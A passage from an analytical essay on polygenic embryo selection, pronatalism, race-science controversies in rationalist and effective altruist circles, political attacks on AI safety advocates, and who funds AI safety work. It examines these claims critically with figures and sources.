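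Disability scholars object that selection expresses contempt for disabled people by treating their lives as something to avoid. Some conservatives agree. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a Heritage Foundation report, argues that screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love. The usual reply is that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida shows no contempt for people who have it. The comparison is imperfect, because folic acid protects a child while selection replaces one possible child with another. Still, a parent can want to spare a child pain without thinking less of anyone. That defence works well for selection against a painful disease, but less well for ranking embryos by IQ, because a low score need not involve any suffering.

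### How embryo selection works

A polygenic score starts with a study of hundreds of thousands of adults, in which geneticists look for small genetic differences that go with a trait. Each difference has a tiny effect. For height, according to Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, it is between a tenth of a millimetre and a millimetre. The clinic and the company then take these steps:

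1. Doctors give the woman hormones, collect her eggs and fertilise them. A typical cycle produces about five viable embryos.
2. After several days of growth, an embryologist removes a few cells from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.
4. The company counts each embryo's copies of the relevant variants, multiplies them by their estimated effects and adds up the results.
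5. The parents choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

The expected gain is the expected maximum of *n* random draws times the spread of the score among siblings:

Gain = E(n) × σ × r ÷ √2

- **σ** is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ.
- **r²** is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts, so r is its square root.
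- **√2** appears because the variance of the score among siblings is half its variance in the population.
- **E(n)** is how far the best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and only 2.51 for a hundred.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that predicted 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The square root of 0.043 is 0.207, so the spread in predicted IQ among siblings is 15 × 0.207 ÷ 1.414, or 2.2 points. The formula then gives a gain of 2.6 points from five embryos and 3.4 from ten. The paper's simulations of embryos from real people's genomes gave gains of about 2.5 and 3 points, respectively.

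Shulman and Bostrom (2014) had given a much larger figure in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, so the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. The mathematics is the same in both papers. A spread of 7.5 points requires a score that predicts half of all differences in IQ, which no score could do in 2014 or can do now. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what a mature technology might achieve. The 2016 blog post put accurate prediction five to ten years away, and that period has now passed.

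Other estimates differ for the same reason. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, assumes that a score could eventually predict 33%. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses comparisons between siblings to put the ceiling at 14%.

The newest figures come from Herasight, a company that sells an IQ prediction. Its researchers tested their score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a short reasoning test. The results imply that the score predicts about 13% of the variance, or 20% after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. The correction, which Gusev's ceiling does not include, is reasonable in principle because parents care about ability, not the result of one noisy test. But Herasight keeps the details of its score secret,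 so outsiders can't rebuild it.

| Estimate | Share of IQ differences predicted | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 9 |
| Herasight's sibling test | 13% to 20% | 5.8 to 7.3 (calculated from the formula) |
| The Infinitesimal | 14% | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 |

If Herasight's results hold up, the potential gain has roughly doubled since 2019. That gain is an average, and individual children will vary widely around it. Karavani and colleagues calculated that, with a score that predicted 15% of the variance in IQ, the highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that in real families with about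 ten grown children each, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families. Parents who select for several traits at once also gain less on each.

Disease risk works differently, because a small change can move someone across a diagnostic line. In one of Gusev's simulations, choosing among ten embryos lowers body mass index by about one point but cuts the number of people above 40 by nearly 45%. Someone who goes from 41 to 40 counts as a success, though their health has hardly changed. The same reduction would mean much more for a disease such as cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer scores in real embryos. Choosing by score instead of ordinary embryo quality typically changed the chosen embryo's rank by only 10 to 12 points, and nobody knows whether that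 would affect a child's health.

### The companies

Genomic Prediction launched the first commercial test in 2019, and about 150 clinics offer it, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*. Its competitors now sell much more. These descriptions are the companies' own, and the prices are from 2025:

| Company | What it says it offers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Risk scores for common diseases | $3,250 for five embryos |
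| Orchid | Nearly the whole genome, over 1,200 single-gene conditions and common diseases | $2,500 an embryo |
| Nucleus | About 2,000 hereditary diseases, plus height, eye colour and intelligence | $5,999 |
| Herasight | Disease risks, a longevity index, height and IQ | Up to $50,000 |

Orchid's investors include Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe, and Dylan Field of the design company Figma. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has backed Nucleus. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest embryo, the expected gain over choosing at random is about seven points, so an advertisement that quotes the gap would make the benefit sound twice as large.

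The companies also accuse one another of exaggeration. Herasight has called Nucleus's predictions unreliable and says Orchid improved its Alzheimer's predictor by including age, which is useless for telling embryos apart. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* calls the technology "ready".

Professional bodies currently advise against polygenic embryo testing. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that nobody had proved the clinical value of these tests, and the Center for Genetics and Society quotes the College's position that clinics should not offer them for now. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) gives the same advice. Its ethics committee also rejects any use for non-medical traits in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026). Clinics and companies can ignore this advice because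 American law allows the tests. The sociologist Sam Trejo points out in Live Science (2026) that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that misleading advertising has few consequences. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) wants governments to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

### Pronatalism

Pronatalists think people, or some people, should have more children. Elon Musk, who has at least 14, has called population collapse a bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. Fertility has fallen. A stable population needs 2.1 children per woman, so if women have 1.4 each, every generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. But the United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, so a collapse is more plausible in a later century than in this one.

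Malcolm and Simone Collins, a couple in Pennsylvania, are the best-known pronatalists in technology circles. They used polygenic scores to choose among their embryos, and they hope to found a lasting culture of large families. By their calculation, if each of their descendants had eight children for eleven generations, the last generation would number about 8.6 billion. They oppose forcing anyone to have children.

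Pronatalists want more births for different reasons. Many religious conservatives want more marriages and larger families, and some of them oppose IVF altogether. The Heritage Foundation, for example, is pro-family and opposes embryo screening. Economists such as Dean Spears and Michael Geruso worry that a shrinking population would produce fewer new ideas, and they defend reproductive freedom. Technological pronatalists like the Collinses tend to welcome embryo selection. Another group cares mainly about which nation or race has the children. People from several of these groups have met at the Natal Conference, which Kevin Dolan first organised in Austin in 2023.

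Only some pronatalist ideas resemble eugenics. A child allowance for every family has little in common with Galton's plan, but wanting clever people to have more children is very close to it. Bostrom came close to this view in his 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic" pressures as a possible danger. He noted that intellectually successful people had fewer children in some places, and suggested that humanity might slowly become less intelligent as a result. But he thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant long before evolution had much effect, so he did not propose doing anything about birth rates.

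### Links with AI safety

People close to AI safety helped start the serious study of embryo selection for intelligence. Carl Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he worked on his paper with Bostrom, as MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) records. Karavani and colleagues cite only two earlier mathematical studies that suggested large gains, one by Shulman and Bostrom and the other by Branwen, a longtime contributor to LessWrong. Alexander, who discloses a conflict of interest concerning Herasight, also reached a large rationalist audience with his favourable review of the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to existential risk research, gave almost half a million dollars to the Collinses' pronatalist foundation in 2022.

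Other apparent links are weaker. Thiel's fund invested in Nucleus, but he is now openly hostile to AI safety advocates. Most of the embryo companies' customers presumably just want a healthy baby. Interpretability research and tests for dangerous abilities have no connection with reproduction, and someone can fear AI while opposing everything those companies do.

The most direct intellectual link is the hope that smarter people could solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this in their book, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, now promotes reproductive genetics partly for this reason. Ordinary embryo selection would help very little. About 90,000 American babies a year come from IVF, and at ordinary rates about 120 of them would have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the group's average by six points, the number would be about 420. But nearly 5,000 such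 people are already born in the United States every year, and the additional 300 would need more than twenty years to become researchers.

Some people therefore hope for iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Several generations of selection could then take a few years instead of a century. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and calls it a possible path to superintelligence. Nobody can yet make human eggs and sperm this way. The children would also be less closely related to the couple raising them, and repeated crossing could cause inbreeding.

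Even if the method worked tomorrow, the first children would have to grow up. The plan therefore makes little sense for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, unless governments first stop companies from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt, so their position is consistent, but the halt would have to last for decades.

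## Race science and far-right ties in rationalist and effective altruist circles

Gebru and Torres think that ranking embryos by predicted IQ and believing that some races are born less intelligent than others both carry on the attitudes of the eugenicists. Parents who rank their embryos are choosing among their own possible children and need not hold that belief about race. Gebru and Torres's best-known evidence about race is an email that Nick Bostrom wrote as a student.

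### Bostrom's email

In a 1996 discussion of offensive communication styles on the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. According to the text in The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*, he said he was talking about average IQ and did not dislike black people. He added that most people would hear only hatred, and used a racial slur to illustrate this.

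Torres found the email, according to The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom’s perfect congruence with bigotry*. Bostrom heard that someone was searching the archives and published the passage himself in January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it "disgusting" and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive capacity. He said the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his field and left it to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

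Bostrom's "then or now" is hard to reconcile with an email in which he said he thought the sentence was true. The Daily Beast also noted that he did not explicitly apologise for the claim about IQ. He could reasonably leave a question in genetics to geneticists, but he had once stated an opinion about average IQ and could have said whether he still held it.

Oxford University condemned Bostrom's email and opened an inquiry. According to a short extract he later added to his apology, the university told him in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere. The university closed his Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, but the conflict between the university and the institute did not start with the email. According to the institute's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research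 Shuts Down* (2024), the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money since 2020.

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded to the apology in a single paragraph that condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and said that effective altruists believe all people count equally. Habryka of LessWrong objected that this was not a core belief of the movement. He noted, for example, that common ways of measuring health benefits give more weight to saving the young. Others replied that the Centre obviously meant that one person's wellbeing matters as much as another's. The Centre later said that it had drafted the paragraph for journalists and that posting it to the community was a mistake.

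Some members found the debate itself painful. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023) described debating race and IQ as "exceptionally emotionally tough", and its author did not plan to take much part.

### What geneticists say

Bostrom's email did not mention genes. Psychologists agree that Americans who identify as black score lower on IQ tests on average than those who identify as white, but they disagree about why. Supporters of "human biodiversity", or HBD, say that races differ genetically in intelligence and behaviour, a claim critics call scientific racism.

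Showing that genes affect intelligence within a group does not show that they explain a gap between groups. If a farmer sows half a bag of varied seeds in rich soil and half in poor soil, and treats every plant within a field alike, differences in height within each field will be almost entirely genetic. But the difference between the fields' averages will come from the soil. The same problem arises in comparing Black and white Americans, who have grown up in very different conditions.

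Polygenic scores are unreliable for comparing racial groups because they work best for people of European descent and can also pick up differences in upbringing that correlate with ancestry. Racial categories are also crude, since roughly 85% of human genetic variation is found within populations rather than between them. In 2018 the American Society of Human Genetics denounced attempts to use genetics to support racial supremacy.

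The Harvard geneticist David Reich argued the same year that his colleagues should not rule out average genetic differences between populations, even in cognitive traits. But he also criticised writers who claimed to know what those differences were and said they matched old stereotypes. Nobody has shown that genes explain any of the gap in test scores.

### The Manifest conference

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. About 600 people attended it in June 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by the organisation behind LessWrong. A week later, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to racists and eugenicists.

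The speakers included Richard Hanania, who wrote white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s and has since renounced it; Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote the paper "Defending Eugenics"; and the pronatalists Malcolm and Simone Collins. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) objects that Anomaly's "eugenics" covers voluntary choices such as screening embryos, whereas many readers would think of the Nazis. It also lists factual errors in the Guardian's report, none of which concerned who had spoken. In one, the report described a grant-making charity as a prediction market. Quillette says the newspaper took nearly two days to correct the errors.

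Austin Chen, one of the organisers, replied in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He listed 57 featured speakers, most of whom had nothing to do with race or eugenics, and took responsibility for inviting about two-thirds of the special guests. He had invited Hanania for supporting prediction markets, although he found some of Hanania's posts "quite distasteful". He had enjoyed a talk by Anomaly on embryo screening. Chen guessed that 15% to 25% of attendees were effective altruists, and said no effective altruist funder had sponsored the festival.

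The organisers knew that inviting controversial speakers to the 2024 festival was risky. A speaker had withdrawn the year before because of Hanania, and Manifold (2023), the prediction-market company that Chen co-founded, said it had not decided lightly to invite him. A couple of months before the 2024 festival, the organisers worried that they had invited too many controversial people, so Chen looked for guests who were "warm, kind and gracious" to balance them.

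A pseudonymous attendee wrote in *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024) that the Guardian's article was flawed, but agreed that there had been many "problematic people". They counted eight special guests at Manifest and a related event, LessOnline, whom they would place in the eugenics or HBD camp. They also described people sounding out strangers with euphemisms, such as an interest in "demographics". Curtis Yarvin, an anti-democratic blogger, did not attend but held a party at his house for attendees. By this account, nearly all the "vaguely racist" guests went, but so did many people who were probably just curious, so going to the party is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs.

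Nobody knows how many people at Manifest accepted racial theories. A commenter counted 279 sign-ups for four Saturday sessions by speakers linked with eugenics or race, about 4% of the roughly 7,000 sign-ups for the whole festival, though that total includes dinners and parties. All four sessions ranked first or second in their time slots. In the discussion *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, someone guessed that more than 10% of attendees were curious about "human biodiversity" (HBD) or would join in discussions of it. The guess includes sceptics as well as believers, since another participant replied that they would happily join in but thought many of the claims were "bunk".

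A black attendee commented on Chen's post that they had overheard someone ask Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". They wrote that this "did not feel great", though many of the edgier guests were very kind to them, and that they did not blame people who stayed away. A professional forecaster wrote that he stayed away because he wanted to talk about forecasting without having to "balance out" such guests.

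### Neoreaction

Yarvin, a programmer, began the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. His writing became the basis of neoreaction, and his main ideas were these:

- **The Cathedral.** Universities and the press work like an established church. Nobody coordinates them, but they reward the same opinions, so they decide what voters think and what governments do.
- **Government as a company.** A state should have owners and a chief executive with full authority. Residents would be customers with no vote.
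- **Patchwork.** The world should consist of many small states of this kind. Their rulers would treat people well because unhappy residents could move away.

The last idea depends heavily on people being able to leave. A ruler who answered to nobody could close the border, and poor people often cannot move even when it is open. Yarvin says he is not a white nationalist, but he has endorsed the claim that black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons.

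The British philosopher Nick Land developed these ideas in "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012). He argues that democratic politicians must bribe impatient voters until nothing is left of what earlier generations saved. Like Yarvin, he prefers "exit" to "voice", meaning that people should leave a society they dislike rather than argue for change. In *Speculative Whiteness*, the literary scholar Jordan Carroll writes that Land divides humanity into "nerds", whose skill supports the economy, and "the masses", whom he compares to apes. Land expects space settlement to select for intelligence and eventually produce a separate species. He includes high-status East Asians in his elite, so he is not an orthodox white nationalist, but Carroll finds that he shares white nationalists' hostility to black people.

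The future in space that Land imagines clearly resembles the TESCREAL utopia Torres describes. But Land looks forward to a species hostile to the rest of us, while longtermists generally hope the future will be good for everyone in it.

Neoreactionaries and rationalists met early and mostly online. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias, and in 2010 he debated its founder, the economist Robin Hanson, on whether prediction markets should guide government policy. Michael Anissimov, a former media director of Yudkowsky's institute, became a neoreactionary and helped start the blog More Right. They also shared a patron, Peter Thiel. He began funding the institute in 2005, as Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* recounts, and his venture firm later invested in Yarvin's software company. In a 2009 essay, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy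 were compatible.

In 2013, after a journalist linked the rationalist and neoreactionary movements, Yudkowsky replied that LessWrong was "explicitly pro-Enlightenment" and that More Right was not an offshoot of it. The site's 2016 survey suggests he was right about its readers, since only 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) called themselves neoreactionaries. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about 72% placed themselves on the left or centre left, and about 3% on the right or centre right.

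Neither survey result shows how common belief in innate racial differences is, because someone can hold that belief and still vote for a left-wing party. After Bostrom's apology, a participant in the forum discussion *Does it matter that some EAs think black people are stupider* objected to the phrase "many EAs" and asked for a representative survey. The objection was fair, and it applies equally to claims that such views are rare.

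### Scott Alexander

Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex, is the most widely read rationalist to have written about both neoreaction and race. In 2013 he set out the neoreactionaries' case as persuasively as he could, then published "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a rebuttal the length of a short book. Neoreactionaries claimed that life had become more dangerous and less orderly as kings lost power. Alexander replied that murder was far more common in medieval Europe than it is now, and that England's monarchs had faced repeated rebellions and civil wars.

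Alexander was more sympathetic to neoreactionary views on race, at least in private. In a 2014 email that the recipient published in 2021, he wrote that HBD was "probably partially correct" and that neoreactionaries produced mostly garbage but also some valuable insights. He asked the recipient not to tell anyone. His rebuttal of neoreaction may still have been sincere, since a person can reject monarchy and accept a claim about heredity, but it is not evidence of what he thought about race.

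The email came out soon after a New York Times article about Alexander's blog. The article said he had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray and immediately mentioned Murray's views on race and IQ. Alexander protested that in his post he had agreed with Murray about poverty. He was right about the post, and the article's wording was misleading, even though the email then showed that he took some of the racial claims seriously.

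In January 2025 Alexander argued that the psychologist Richard Lynn's very low estimates of average IQ in some African countries were plausible. He cited malnutrition, disease and poor schooling as reasons to expect low scores. These are environmental explanations, though Lynn himself believed in innate racial differences. Many researchers reject Lynn's estimates for the good reason that he relied on small and unrepresentative samples.

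### Thiel and the Trump administration

Thiel no longer supports the people he once funded. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second of his San Francisco lectures on the Antichrist, he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". He has since published the theory in two essays in the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel thinks the treaties and regulators AI safety researchers ask for would give a future tyrant the means to rule the world, though he does not accuse the researchers of knowingly serving evil. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies.

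Thiel has continued the lectures in Paris, Rome and Nashville. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he told his Nashville audience this autumn that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". *EA as Antichrist* quotes him as saying on another occasion that the Antichrist would probably appear to be a great humanitarian and philanthropist, "as an effective altruist".

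The Trump administration's quarrel with effective altruists began with Anthropic, some of whose founders have ties to the movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in late 2025 of "fearmongering" to manipulate the government. The company also annoyed the White House around that time by objecting to some uses of its models, including surveillance. In February 2026 Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a post that singled out effective altruism for attack, according to Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*.

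By September the Trump administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics saw this as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

These breaks are strong evidence that effective altruists and the tech right are not political allies now, though Thiel's money helped Yudkowsky's institute in its early years and some neoreactionaries came out of rationalist circles. Vice President JD Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel funded, has cited Yarvin with approval and serves in the administration that is attacking effective altruists. Thiel's complaint also concerns a real difference in values. He distrusts humanitarians who want to redistribute wealth and coordinate governments, and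 Land despises the masses those humanitarians want to help.

Critics can still say that the two sides are related. *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?* (Dolgert, 2026), a political scientist's slides on the lectures, discusses Thiel's talk of apocalypse as typical of TESCREAL thinkers, and Torres expects bitter disputes among these thinkers. The breaks also aren't evidence of anyone's views on race, because Thiel and Hegseth were objecting to regulation and to limits on the use of AI, and people who are enemies over AI policy can still hold the same opinion of *The Bell Curve*.

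### Open discussion or shared premises?

Rationalists usually attribute these episodes to their norms of discussion. They will listen to almost anyone who argues politely, so people turned away from other conferences tend to end up at theirs. Critics reply that nobody has time for every disreputable idea, so the ones a community chooses to hear show what it already finds plausible. In this case, they say, rationalists and race scientists share the premise that intelligence matters enormously and is largely inherited.

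The guest list at Manifest gives the critics some support. Most of the controversial guests were interested in heredity and birth rates, whereas organisers who were simply tolerant might also have invited admirers of Stalin or opponents of vaccines. Chen partly answers this by saying that prediction markets attract more people from the right than from the left. An interest in embryo screening, which doesn't require any belief about race, also explains some of the invitations.

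The community's reactions fit the other explanation better. Alexander would have had little reason to write his rebuttal of neoreaction if his readers already agreed with it. When the Collinses argued for pronatalism on the effective altruism movement's forum, effective altruists mostly downvoted their case, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom within days.

A taste for open discussion can also produce these beliefs. In his 1996 email, Bostrom wrote that the more "counterintuitive and repugnant" a statement was, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was logically correct. Someone who shares this taste may find a claim more credible because it offends people, a bias that a community devoted to studying biases ought to worry about.

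Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- An anonymous survey could ask rationalists, effective altruists and outsiders of similar age, education and occupation whether they think races differ innately in intelligence. If open discussion is the whole explanation, the typical member should be no more likely than the outsiders to say yes.
- The survey could also ask when people formed this opinion. If most believers already held it when they joined, the community attracted them. If most acquired it later, the community may have persuaded them.
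- Researchers could compare invitations over several years, to see whether organisers are as willing to invite people who are notorious for other reasons.

The two explanations may also become harder to separate over time, because tolerance changes who stays. Suppose 30 of 600 regular attendees, or 5%, believe in racial differences. If each year a fifth of the remaining non-believers leave because they dislike the company, and nobody replaces them, about 187 of the original 570 will remain after five years. The believers will then make up 14% of the group, even though no one has changed their mind. Chen had worried about this effect before the festival, and the forecaster who stayed away is an example of it.

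## Billionaire money and the charge of technocratic rule

The beliefs of rationalists and effective altruists matter much more because these groups have money and access to governments, and their critics say they have too much of both. These critics argue that a few billionaires pay for most AI safety work, and that the people they fund want to put a few experts or governments in charge of a technology that affects everyone.

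### Who pays for AI safety

The figures for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026:

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
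| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
| Nine others | Various | $62 million | $338 million | 18% |

Many of these figures are estimates, and the list counts some money twice because funders also give to one another. But Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna, are clearly the dominant donors. They provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, almost as much as Tallinn, the fund's original backer.

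Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown quickly, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, then another $352 million in August 2026 alone (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). AI is still only about half of its work. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year. It has also promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective health programmes (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

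In 2022 the field briefly had another very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which committed about $160 million to AI, pandemics and other causes within a few months. Its staff resigned that November as his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Some grantees never received what the fund had promised, and the bankruptcy estate pursued others, including the organisation that runs Lighthaven, for money they had already received.

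Some of the same donors also invested in the companies. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023), Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Religion News Service also counts Karnofsky among Anthropic's backers, but Politico names only Moskovitz. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. In October 2026, Coefficient said it would by default give its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it had no financial interest in the policies it funds.

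This rule does not cover its donors, who may soon include many more people with AI fortunes. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. A tenth of that, given away each year, would be $37 billion, about 20 times what Manifund's funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. A smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

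Governments also pay for safety research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, the year Britain started its AI safety institute with £100 million. Coefficient's growth may since have put philanthropy ahead again. AI companies seldom publish their safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year.

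### Industry money

All this is tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, chips and other infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is about 450 times the total in Manifund's list. The ratio exaggerates the difference in influence, because a data centre costs far more than a policy paper, but it still makes it hard to believe that safety donors are directing the industry.

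Both sides spend money on elections. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that political funds backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. The largest network, Leading the Future, faced the Anthropic-funded Public First. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York.

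The industry did less well in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI funds lost. Public First called this a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation, but Democrats generally did well that year, so AI may have had little to do with the losses.

### An "epistemic community"

Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people in the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, take career advice from the community and get a job at an AI company, while continuing to read the forums. Members who move into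 companies, universities and governments carry the community's assumptions with them. Ahmed and colleagues think that FTX's money helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022, and that the community stayed strong after the money disappeared.

Climate scientists also form an epistemic community, so the term is not an accusation in itself. AI safety researchers, however, built more of their system themselves. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe funders who paid for courses, forums and training programmes because universities offered almost nothing on the subject. Much of the resulting work appeared without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by leaving its baggage behind.

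### Fellows in Washington

Politico's October 2023 article described a more direct route to influence. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading on AI for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of a senator who was planning a licensing system for AI developers. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation.

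Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that this network would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. A specialist in congressional oversight saw a conflict of interest because the fellows' backers had ties to companies that new laws might affect.

Horizon's director replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it played no active part in choosing fellows, and that other organisations, including a major scientific association, also funded fellows in Congress. According to a 2022 document that Politico found, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but also valued ideological diversity. This is evidence that the programme preferred such candidates, but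 not that it required applicants to share that interest. Fortune's (2023) summary of the story, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, is too strong, since Politico got some of its information about the fellows from Horizon's own website.

Raji also feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden only the companies rich enough to build them. If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with $20 million would spend half. But if the law covered only the most powerful models, the smaller company would pay nothing until it tried to build one. Raji could therefore be right that licensing would protect OpenAI from would-be rivals, even if Levine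 is right that it would not burden other companies.

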